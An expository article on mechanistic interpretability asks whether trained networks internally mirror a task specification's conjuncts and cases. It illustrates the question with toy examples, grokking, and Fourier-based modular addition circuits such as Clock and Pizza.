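# Do neural networks' learned mechanisms follow the logical structure of the task specification?

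## What it means for a network to follow the structure of a written rule

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random values, runs the network on many examples, and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. The trained network performs the task, but its developers usually cannot explain how.

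Engineers who train a neural network often have a specification, which is a written statement of what the system must output for each input. Specifications tend to have parts. A lender's rule might require an income above some level and a clean credit record, and each condition joined by "and" is a conjunct. A tax rule might treat residents one way and non-residents another, and each class of inputs with its own rule is a case. A network trained on such a task may or may not develop internal parts that match the conjuncts and cases. This matters in practice because an engineer could hope to check matching parts one at a time.

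### Inside a network

A network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. A network made only of such layers is a multilayer perceptron.

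Large language models use the transformer design, which alternates layers of this kind with attention layers. A transformer treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate list of activations for each position in the sequence. Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes how much information one position should take from each of the others.

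Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a network's weights as implementing a neural algorithm, a series of steps that turns an input into an output. Those steps are the network's mechanism. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies these steps, as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers often study a circuit, a subset of the components and connections that accounts for one behavior. Finding the right subset is hard because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, the steps don't line up with the obvious components. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may spread over several layers.

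### One rule, three mechanisms

Take two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 5, and the rule "yes if x is at least 3 and y is at least 3". There are 36 possible inputs, and the right answer is yes for nine of them. Here are three mechanisms that follow the rule perfectly:

- Mechanism A has one detector for "x is at least 3" and another for "y is at least 3". Each detector reads 1 or 0, and the output is yes when both read 1.
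- Mechanism B computes the smaller of the two numbers and outputs yes if that number is at least 3.
- Mechanism C stores the nine yes pairs, from (3,3) to (5,5), and outputs yes when the input matches one of them.

Neurons can implement any of these. Mechanism B looks the least like something a network would do, but it needs very little machinery. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a three-neuron ReLU network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, and flipping two signs in it yields the smaller:

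min(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)]

For the input (4,2) this comes to ½ (6 − 2 − 0) = 2.

All three mechanisms give the same outputs on the 36 inputs. Testing other pairs distinguishes Mechanism C, which outputs no for (6,7) because it has not stored that pair. But A and B agree on every pair of numbers, because the smaller number is at least 3 exactly when both are. An engineer therefore can't tell which of the two is running from its outputs alone.

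Something similar happens in networks that nobody designed by hand. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) started from a small network that draws a skull by taking each pixel's coordinates and outputting its color. The network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. The researchers then used SGD to train a second network, with the same architecture and fresh random weights, until its picture was effectively identical, but the two networks had little in common internally. The bred network built left-right symmetry early and had distinct neurons for features such as the eyes and the mouth, and changing one particular weight made the mouth open smoothly. In the SGD-trained network, symmetry appeared only at the final layer, and changing a weight distorted the picture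 in meaningless ways. These networks are tiny and each draws only one picture, so the comparison shows that networks with the same output can differ this much internally, but not how common this is.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

To tell Mechanism A from Mechanism B, an experimenter has to interfere with the computation. One way is ablation, which means removing or disabling part of a network to see what stops working. Jamming Mechanism A's x-detector at 1 makes the network wrongly output yes on the nine inputs where x is below 3 and y is not, while the other 27 answers stay correct. Jamming Mechanism B's smaller number at any fixed value makes all 36 inputs produce the same answer. Deleting one stored pair from Mechanism C changes exactly one answer. The result can also depend heavily on the replacement value. If A's x-detector is jammed at 0 instead of 1, the network outputs no for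 every input, and the experimenter could easily miss that the y-detector still works.

The other way is an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another. For example, the answer for (1,4) is no because x is too small, and the answer for (5,0) is also no. We can run the network on (1,4) but copy in the value of "x is at least 3" from a run on (5,0). In Mechanism A, the x-detector then reads 1, and the y-detector still reads 1 because 4 is at least 3, so the output becomes yes. Mechanism B has only the smaller number to copy, which is 1 for (1,4) and 0 for (5,0), so the output stays no. In Mechanism C, none of the nine stored pairs matches either input, so copying their readings changes nothing.

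One swap is not enough, though. A network can also compute the smaller number as x − ReLU(x − y), with one neuron for x and one for the excess of x over y. Copying the x neuron from (5,0) into (1,4) makes this network compute 5 − 0 = 5, so it outputs yes, just as Mechanism A does. Copying it into (4,2) gives 5 − 2 = 3, and the network outputs yes again, but Mechanism A would output no because y is only 2. Researchers therefore run many swaps and count how often the network's answer agrees with the proposed algorithm's. They also need a baseline for that count. If Mechanism B's smaller number is treated as A's x-detector, the outputs match A's in 972 of the 1,296 possible pairings of inputs, or 75%, largely because so many of the answers are no either way.

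A perfect score doesn't prove that a network follows the structure of the rule either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search almost exhaustively.

- They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the behavior perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average.
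- Working in the other direction, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might live. They found 159 placements that passed every swap, with both algorithms among them.

The experimenter knows where each detector is in the x-and-y example, but has to search for it in a trained network, and an unrestricted search finds many places that fit. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700, while training one network on several logic gates at once reduced that number. Whether large models have the same problem is unknown, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes they don't. Until this is known, passing a swap test makes a mechanism a candidate explanation but doesn't rule out the alternatives.

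### Three requirements for mirroring

A network mirrors a specification when it has an internal part for each conjunct or case and combines those parts the way the specification combines the conjuncts or cases. This definition has three requirements.

1. The network computes a value for each part. Mechanism B doesn't: its internal value is 1 for both (1,4) and (4,1), so nobody could work out from that value whether x is at least 3.
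2. An experimenter can disturb one part and leave the others working.
3. The network combines the values by the specification's own operation.

The requirement that parts can be disturbed separately is close to what Lepori, Serre and Pavlick call structural compositionality in *Break It Down* (2023). They consider rules made of two conditions joined by "and", such as "one shape is inside the other and the two are in contact". If a network has separate parts for the conditions, it should contain a subnetwork that can judge "inside" but not "contact". Ablating that subnetwork should damage judgments of "inside" while largely sparing those of "contact". If the network has learned only the conjunction as a whole, no such subnetwork should exist, and ablation should hurt both judgments equally.

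For a conjunction, the demand about the operation mostly rules out idle parts, such as neurons added to Mechanism B that compute "x is at least 3" and feed into nothing. A network can fail the demand in more ways when the specification has cases. For the specification "if x is at least y, output x; otherwise output y", Geiger and colleagues give a network that computes ½ [ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x + y)]. At most one of the first two neurons is active at a time, so together they indicate which case applies. Geiger and colleagues merge them into a single yes-or-no value and describe the network as using it to choose x or y. That description is accurate for ordinary inputs. But if we copy the values of those two neurons from (5,2) into (1,4), a network that selected by case would output 1, the value of x, while this one outputs ½ (3 + 0 + 5) = 4. The network carries the information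 about the case, but uses it as an amount to add instead of using it to choose between x and y.

Mirroring comes in degrees. Lepori and colleagues found substantial separation in many of their networks and perfect separation in few. Because weights vary continuously, intermediate mechanisms are easy to build. For example, a network could compute a weighted average of the scores from Mechanism A and Mechanism B and output yes when the average reaches one half. It would be right on all 36 inputs whatever the weighting, but applying the swap from (5,0) into (1,4) to A's x-detector would change the answer only if A had at least half the weight.

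Whether a network mirrors a rule also depends on the level of description. Geiger and colleagues work through a model with two conditions, each 0 or 1, and two neurons that store them on axes tilted by 20 degrees. The first neuron holds about 0.94 times the first condition plus 0.34 times the second, so neither neuron corresponds to a single condition. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees recovers both conditions intact, joined by "and". The model therefore mirrors the rule perfectly in directions in activation space but not in individual neurons, so anyone claiming that a network mirrors a rule has to say where in the network the rule's parts are supposed to be.

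Following a specification's structure is different from getting the right answers. Mechanism C gets all 36 answers right without mirroring any part of the specification. A version of Mechanism A with its x-detector set to 4 by mistake has the specification's structure but gets (3,3), (3,4) and (3,5) wrong. Lepori and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that represents color and shape separately but labels a blue circle as a red circle because it has a strong prior for red.

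### What researchers expect to find

The older expectation is that networks resemble Mechanism C. Lepori and colleagues trace it to critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who held that networks match new inputs to learned templates and never break a task into parts. These critics saw this as a reason to build explicit symbolic machinery into AI systems. *Faith and Fate* (2023) presents a milder version, in which the templates are fragments of a computation rather than whole inputs. In its experiments, transformers tended to answer multi-step problems correctly when the steps had appeared often in the training data. This evidence is correlational and comes from models that are now old.

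In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) made the idea precise enough to test. They trained transformers on random lookup tables in which two tokens determine a hidden value, and that value and a third token determine the answer. Two fragments count as equivalent if exchanging one for the other never changed the answer in the training data. A learner that relies on pattern matching alone should handle a new input only if a chain of such exchanges connects it to a training input. Accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, on inputs without such a chain. Among inputs with one, the models learned faster where more training examples supported the exchange.

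Surprisingly, the successful models' activations clustered by the hidden value. Pattern matching had therefore produced an internal value for part of the task, which is roughly what networks lack under the template view. But when one token affected the answer by two routes, the models formed no single representation of the hidden value, only versions that varied with context. Written rules often mention the same quantity in several conditions, so mirroring may be less likely there than in the x-and-y example, although most real specifications are very different from lookup tables.

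The opposite expectation is that training finds programs, meaning compact procedures built from simple, reusable pieces. Many interpretability researchers and people at leading AI companies hold some version of this view, though it isn't the consensus in machine learning. It is motivated by a well-known experiment in which a standard image classifier could memorize a dataset with randomly scrambled labels, yet did well on new images when trained on the true labels. Training seems to favor a short procedure over a long list of memorized answers whenever a short procedure exists. Critics answer that most networks look like a mess inside. Defenders reply that a game console's processor, which certainly runs a program, would also look like a mess to someone probing its transistors one by one. That reply is fair, but it shows only that a network that looks messy could still be running a program.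 Defenders also concede that nobody has yet defined what it means for a set of continuous weights to contain a program.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary training tends to split one concept into redundant pieces and tangle those pieces with unrelated ones, like badly written software full of copied code. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Later models make fewer such errors. Kumar and colleagues respond that the network trained to draw the skull also produced flawless output. If that comparison holds, only evidence from inside the networks can decide the question.

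A network can also learn a clean program that differs from the one a person would write. Mechanism B, for example, is shorter than the specification and correct for all numbers, but it contains neither conjunct. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that the same data nearly always admit several equally plausible clean decompositions. Their example is the graph of y = |x| observed only between −1 and 1, which could be a single V or part of an endless zigzag wave. Sharkey and colleagues warn of "potentially alien cognition" in this sense, and give the example of adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division. A person might add digit by digit and carry, but a small transformer trained on this task learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

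## How a trained network adds modulo n

Adding modulo n means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by n. Clocks do this with n = 12: five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The inputs a and b both lie between 0 and n − 1, so a programmer can write the specification without any division:

- If a + b is less than n, output a + b.
- Otherwise, output a + b − n.

For n = 7, the pair (2,3) gives 5 because the sum is less than 7, while (5,4) gives 9 − 7 = 2 because the sum is at least 7. A network that mirrored this two-case specification would compute the ordinary sum, represent internally whether it is at least n, and use that to decide whether to subtract n. The networks that researchers have reverse-engineered do not test whether the sum is at least n.

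### The standard experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) set up the experiment that later work copied in *Grokking*. They wrote out the complete table of an operation on the numbers modulo 97, trained a small transformer on a random share of the entries, and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol with no digits, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. The network had to learn how the symbols relate from the table alone.

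This is already a problem for the two-case specification, which depends on the order of the numbers. If we rename every number modulo 7 by tripling it, 5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 6. The addition table stays correct, since 5 + 4 = 2 turns into 1 + 5 = 6. But 5 + 4 required subtracting 7, and 1 + 5 doesn't. A learner that sees only symbols therefore can't tell from the table which pairs belong to which case. Power and colleagues point out that, similarly, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 gives the same table as adding modulo 96, with the symbols renamed.

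Their best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training examples was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen examples barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. They called this delayed shift from memorizing to answering unseen examples "grokking". They also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a circle, where adding 8 to each number gives the next.

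Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They studied a transformer with one attention layer of four heads, followed by one layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The modulus was 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs, and they trained on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs). The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

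### The circular code

The mechanism they found treats numbers as positions on a circle. Its steps are:

1. Each input becomes a point on a circle. At frequency 1 with n = 7, the number 5 sits five-sevenths of a turn from the start and 4 sits four-sevenths of a turn from it. At frequency f, the number x sits f·x/n turns from the start. The network stores the point as two coordinates, cos(2πfx/n) and sin(2πfx/n).
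2. The network combines the points for a and b into a point whose angle is the sum of their angles. This takes multiplication, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and a similar identity holds for the sine.
3. For each candidate answer c, the network computes cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n). This equals 1 when c is right and is smaller otherwise.
4. The network does this at several frequencies, adds up the results, and outputs the candidate with the highest total:

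score(c) = Σ_f cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The second step removes the case split. The angles for 5 and 4 add up to nine-sevenths of a turn, which ends at the same point as two-sevenths of a turn, the angle for 2. The network therefore doesn't need to compare the sum with 7 or subtract 7. At a higher frequency f, the extra 7 adds f whole turns, which also leaves the point unchanged.

Here are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7. Frequencies above 3 would add nothing, because the cosine at frequency 4 is the same as at frequency 3, 5 is the same as 2, and 6 is the same as 1.

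| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer already scores highest, but the neighboring answers 1 and 3 come fairly close at 0.62. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores −0.5.

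Combining frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. With modulus 113 and frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies, but a third frequency, 52, lowers its total.

### The evidence for this account

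Modulus 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues found that only six had any real strength in the weights that encode the inputs. The later layers used just five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The small number matters because a Fourier transform can rewrite any list of numbers as a sum of waves, so finding waves alone would prove little. The scoring formula, with a fitted weight for each of the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed waves of a single frequency.

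They then ran ablations and measured the effect on the loss, the error that training tries to reduce.

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly.
- Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was noise.
- The output layer reads ten quantities from the neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

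The ablations also count against a hidden test for whether a + b is at least 113. The yes-or-no result of such a test, written as a sum of waves, spreads over all 56 frequencies and is strongest at frequency 1, which the network doesn't use. If the output depended directly on this result, deleting the other frequencies should have hurt performance, but it improved it. An earlier layer could still use the result without leaving a trace in the output, but that looks unlikely, because the attention weights also follow single-frequency waves, and replacing the 433 neurons with their wave formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

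Four more runs from different random starting weights produced the same mechanism with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from run to run. They can differ because of the renaming argument. Tripling every number turns frequency 1 into frequency 3, so the table does not favor any frequency over another. Nanda and colleagues also found the mechanism with moduli 53 and 109, with two-layer transformers, and when training on larger shares of the table. The fit was looser for networks trained with dropout, a method that randomly disables neurons during training. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalizes the scoring formula to other operations. Researchers still dispute whether all these networks combine the two points in the same way, and *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two versions, known as Clock and Pizza.

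The network fails the first requirement for mirroring because it has no value that indicates which case applies. But this result depends on how the specification is worded. "Start at a on a ring of n places and move forward b places" defines the same outputs without any cases, and the learned mechanism follows that wording quite closely.

### The same code in an image generator

Circular codes for numbers also appear in large language models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) report one in a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They used pictures of the letters A to W to represent the numbers 0 to 22. The network received two pictures and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. It trained on 90% of the pairs. If a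 pair was in the test set, so was its reverse, so the network could not score well just by recognizing that 4 + 5 equals 5 + 4.

When each letter was always shown as the same picture, the network grokked. Its attention layer represented each input separately as waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. The next layer contained products of those waves, with the pairings and signs that the trigonometric addition identities require. These identities explained between 87% and 96% of the variance in the quantities the researchers read out.

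Using 256 different handwritten pictures per letter made the task much harder. The original design never generalized, even with wider layers. After the researchers added a layer before attention that grouped the pictures by letter, the network reached 94% accuracy on unseen pairs. Kim and colleagues also interrupted the 50-step drawing process and replaced the unfinished answer with a wrong letter. When they did this early on, the network could still change it to the right letter. From step 20 onward, it never did and only cleaned up the wrong one. The network divides its work into recognizing letters, adding and drawing, but the adding part still doesn't split into cases.

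### Why training finds this solution

A lookup table would also get every training pair right, so something must favor the circular code. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, began by writing down weights that solve the task, using a simpler network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron has one frequency. It adds a cosine for a to a cosine for b and squares the total, and squaring supplies the multiplication that the mechanism needs:

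(cos A + cos B)² = cos² A + cos² B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Only cos(A + B) is useful. To cancel the other terms, Gromov gave each neuron three phases, which shift its waves for a, for b and for the answer. If the phases for a and b add up to the phase for the answer, the useful terms from all neurons reinforce each other. The other terms keep random phases and largely cancel when there are many neurons. Gromov then trained networks in the ordinary way and found nearly the same weights, with phases that approximately obeyed this rule. These results don't explain why training reaches this solution rather than another.

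*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes the networks that have the largest possible margin on modular addition. The margin on one input is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and a network's margin is its smallest margin on any input. Making all the weights larger inflates the margin, so a fair comparison holds the overall size of the weights fixed. An earlier theorem shows that if training penalizes large weights only slightly, the network that minimizes the training objective comes close to the largest possible margin. Morwani and colleagues proved that every neuron in the largest-margin networks uses a single frequency, and that every possible frequency appears in at least one neuron. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates their result and includes Gromov's rule for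 the phases.

In the n = 7 example, using all three frequencies separates the right answer from the others by a wider margin than using one. With all three, the right answer scores 3 and the others score −0.5, a margin of 3.5. If frequency 1 alone had the same total strength, the right answer would still score 3, but its neighbors would score 1.87, reducing the margin to 1.13.

The theorem assumes squaring neurons, at least 4(n − 1) of them, training on the whole table, and an unusual measure of weight size called the L2,3 norm. That norm equally penalizes concentrating strength in one frequency and spreading it over many, which makes the comparison above fair. The same network also has solutions without any clean frequencies, but their margins are smaller. The conditions may be stricter than necessary, since a ReLU network that Morwani and colleagues trained with an ordinary penalty on weight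 size also developed wave-shaped weights. However, the theorem predicts that every frequency appears, while the transformers used only three to five of 56. The theorem also identifies the best network without showing that training reaches it.

### How one frequency takes over a neuron

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow the training process. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on the whole addition table for modulus 23. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies appeared.

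At the start, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. For each one, let α be its strength in the neuron's input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D the mismatch between the phases, which is zero when they obey Gromov's rule. While the weights are still small, the strengths change at approximately these rates:

- α grows at the rate 2n · α · β · cos D
- β grows at the rate n · α² · cos D

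Neither formula contains any other frequency or any other neuron, so each frequency grows on its own. Strong frequencies grow faster, and so do well-aligned ones, because cos D is largest when D is zero. Training also pushes D toward zero, and pushes harder as the frequency gets stronger. A small initial advantage therefore becomes a large one. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, since the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. They proved that if all frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest initial mismatch very probably comes to dominate.

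The proof assumes squaring neurons, very small starting weights, training on the whole table, and infinitely small training steps. It covers only the early part of training, but the phases have lined up by the end of that part. In practice, squaring neurons train badly because a few outgrow the rest. The experiments suggest that ReLU networks rely on much the same mechanism. When the researchers replaced the ReLUs in a trained network with squaring or absolute values, accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing them with cubing reduced accuracy to about chance, because cubing lacks the symmetric component that does the multiplying.

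Two later papers narrow the claim. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency, so training on this task does not always produce clean frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that He and colleagues describe the weights in terms of frequencies from the outset, which presupposes that this is the right description, and tries instead to derive the frequencies from the statistics of the training data. This is a fair objection to the proof as an explanation of where the waves come from, but it doesn't affect the finding that trained networks contain them.

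He and colleagues also calculated the total output of a network with squaring neurons and an even spread of frequencies and phases. Their design uses the same weights for both inputs, so some of the unwanted terms no longer cancel, and 2a and 2b get extra points. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, those are 10 and 8, or 3 and 1 modulo 7. Up to a common factor, the right answer 2 scores 2.5, the answers 1 and 3 score 0.75, and the other four score −1. The right answer still scores highest for every input. These errors are unrelated to the boundary between the two written cases, so concentrating tests on sums near n would be a poor way to find this network's narrowest margins.

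### Whether a network has to memorize first

The network learns its circular code gradually, before its accuracy on unseen pairs suddenly jumps. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's performance throughout training with only its five final frequencies, and its performance on the training pairs without them. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorized and the five frequencies played no role. From then until about epoch 9,400, it developed the circular code and came to rely on it for the training pairs, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low because the memorized answers still interfered. The network gradually lost those answers between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, and only then did accuracy on unseen pairs jump.

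They attribute the switch to weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training. Memorizing each pair takes more total weight than the circular code does, so weight decay favors the code. The network generalized without delay when trained on 60% or more of the table, but did not generalize within 40,000 epochs when trained on 20% or less.

He and colleagues found a somewhat different starting point when they trained on 75% of the table. While still memorizing, their network already had a rough circular code. One frequency was strongest in each neuron, and the others added noise that weight decay later removed. The network scored about 70% on the test pairs at that stage, but it was right only on pairs whose reverse it had trained on and failed completely on the others.

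Weight decay can't fully explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some substitute, but Gromov got grokking from plain gradient descent with neither, and Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run.

In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) removed the memorizing phase by forcing the list of activations at each position in a transformer to have a fixed length, so that only its direction could carry information. When trained on 30% of the table for modulus 113, standard transformers took 54,160 epochs on average to generalize. The fixed-length ones took about 2,400, with or without weight decay, and their accuracy on training and unseen pairs rose together. Making every attention head weight all positions equally also eliminated the delay in an otherwise standard transformer. The faster networks still used the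 circular code, since keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the output preserved more than 99% accuracy.

So a network can learn the circular code without memorizing first, and the long delay in the early experiments came partly from the architecture. But changing the architecture in this way doesn't help on every task. Yildirim also trained networks to combine reorderings of five objects, a task in which the order of the two inputs matters and a circular code is not enough. Standard transformers generalized in eight of ten runs, while the fixed-length ones memorized the training examples and failed on unseen ones in all ten.

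## Do different networks learn the same way to add modulo n?

The networks in the previous section place numbers on circles, and none of them appears to test whether a + b is at least n. They could still differ in how they combine the points for a and b. If they all used the same method, an engineer could work out one decomposition and expect to find it in any network trained on the task. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether they do.

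### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and reported two algorithms. Clock adds the angles of the two points, as in the account by Nanda and colleagues. Pizza averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. At frequency f, a candidate answer c gets these scores:

- Clock: cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)
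- Pizza: |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The extra factor in Pizza is the distance from the center of the circle to the midpoint. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the two points are neighbors, so their midpoint is near the rim and the factor is 0.90. For 6 + 3, which has the same answer, the points are almost opposite each other and the factor is 0.22. The right answer still scores highest, but by a much smaller margin.

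The problem is worse when the two points are exactly opposite, because their midpoint is then the center of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, this happens for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, so Pizza can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10 at that frequency. Using several frequencies helps, because points that are opposite at one frequency are often close at another. For 6 + 3 modulo 7, the factor rises to 0.90 at frequency 2.

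Pizza also handles the wraparound differently. The midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or directly opposite. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the center, though sometimes on opposite sides of the center. The network merges the two sides by taking absolute values, each of which needs only two ReLU neurons because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It then recovers the full angle using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

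Pizza mirrors the two-case specification no better than Clock does. The side of the line on which a midpoint falls doesn't determine whether 7 must be subtracted. At frequency 1, the midpoints for 5 + 4 and 2 + 0 lie on opposite sides of the line for the answer 2, and only 5 + 4 requires subtracting 7. But the midpoints for 0 + 5 and 1 + 4 lie on opposite sides of the line for the answer 5, and neither sum requires subtraction. Pizza also takes an absolute value, which discards the side.

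### How to tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers with different attention layers. One used uniform attention, which weights both positions equally, and the other learned its attention weights. Clock needs multiplication, while Pizza needs only absolute values. Learned attention provides multiplication because it scales activations by amounts that depend on the input.

They used three tests:

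- **Gradient symmetricity** measures whether nudging the internal code for a affects the scores in the same way as nudging the code for b. It should be close to 100% for Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two points. The uniform-attention network scored 99% and the learned-attention network 33%.
- **Distance irrelevance** measures how little the right answer's score depends on a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1. Low values suggest Pizza. The uniform-attention network scored 0.17 and the learned-attention network 0.85.
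- **Circle isolation** keeps one circle in the input code and deletes the rest. In the uniform-attention network, the Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. That network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, while the learned-attention network got every sum right with three.

They then trained many networks with attention somewhere between uniform and fully learned. As the learned part grew stronger, the networks' algorithm switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. The switch required a stronger learned part in wider networks. After several tries, they also found a very wide network with fully learned attention that met their definition of Pizza.

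Some networks scored between Clock and Pizza on the tests. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such a network uses both methods, Clock at some frequencies and Pizza at others.

### Sets that contain the answer

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these differences are details and that all the networks follow a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

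The theorem uses cosets. If m divides n, a coset is the set of all numbers from 0 to n − 1 that leave the same remainder when divided by m. With n = 6 and m = 3, the cosets are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

Suppose we want 40 + 61 modulo 91, where 91 = 7 × 13. We can work with the two divisors separately:

1. Modulo 7, both 40 and 61 leave remainder 5. Since 5 + 5 = 10, the answer must leave remainder 3, so it is one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 87.
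2. Modulo 13, the remainders are 1 and 9, so the answer must leave remainder 10. That leaves 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.
3. Only 10 is in both sets, so the answer is 10.

This is correct, since 40 + 61 = 101 and 101 − 91 = 10, but we never compared the sum with 91. The theorem guarantees a single answer whenever the divisors have no common factor.

A circular code can represent a coset exactly. With n = 91 and frequency 13, the number x is placed 13x/91 = x/7 turns around the circle, so all numbers with the same remainder modulo 7, which form a coset, share a point. But many of the networks in this debate add modulo a prime such as 59 or 113, which has no divisors other than 1 and itself.

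McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, which is a run of numbers that are neighbors on the circle at a given frequency. At frequency 11 with n = 66, the multiples of 6 all land exactly on the starting point. With n = 67 they miss it slightly. 6 lands 1/67 of a turn before the start and 12 lands 2/67 before it, while 61 lands 1/67 after it. The numbers 55, 61, 0, 6 and 12 are then neighbors and form an approximate coset.

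On this account, each frequency favors an approximate coset that contains the answer, and the network outputs the number that these cosets share. McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. If a network used about ln n randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer would have a 50% chance of beating every other answer by more than 15% of the right answer's score. For n = 113, ln n is about 4.7, and the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies.

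McCracken and colleagues studied many more networks than earlier researchers did. They trained multilayer perceptrons and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers.

- The number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve as the modulus ranged from 3 to 4,999 for perceptrons and from 7 to 4,013 for transformers. The moduli included primes, products of several factors and powers of two.
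- Replacing neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In the deeper layers of transformers, the fit also needed waves in a + b, not only separate waves in a and b.
- Zhong and colleagues had classified only 34% of their accurate one-layer transformers as having circular codes, and some of the others looked like lines or tangled curves when plotted. McCracken and colleagues found that these shapes appear when the axes of the plot come from different frequencies.

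The logarithmic count doesn't hold for the simplest networks, which have one hidden layer and no learned input code. They use every available frequency, as He and colleagues also found, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or a learned code reduces the number. The networks also don't carry out the exact theorem when they could. With n = 66, they favored frequencies that give exact cosets, but McCracken and colleagues report that networks often learned just one such frequency alongside others that give only approximate cosets.

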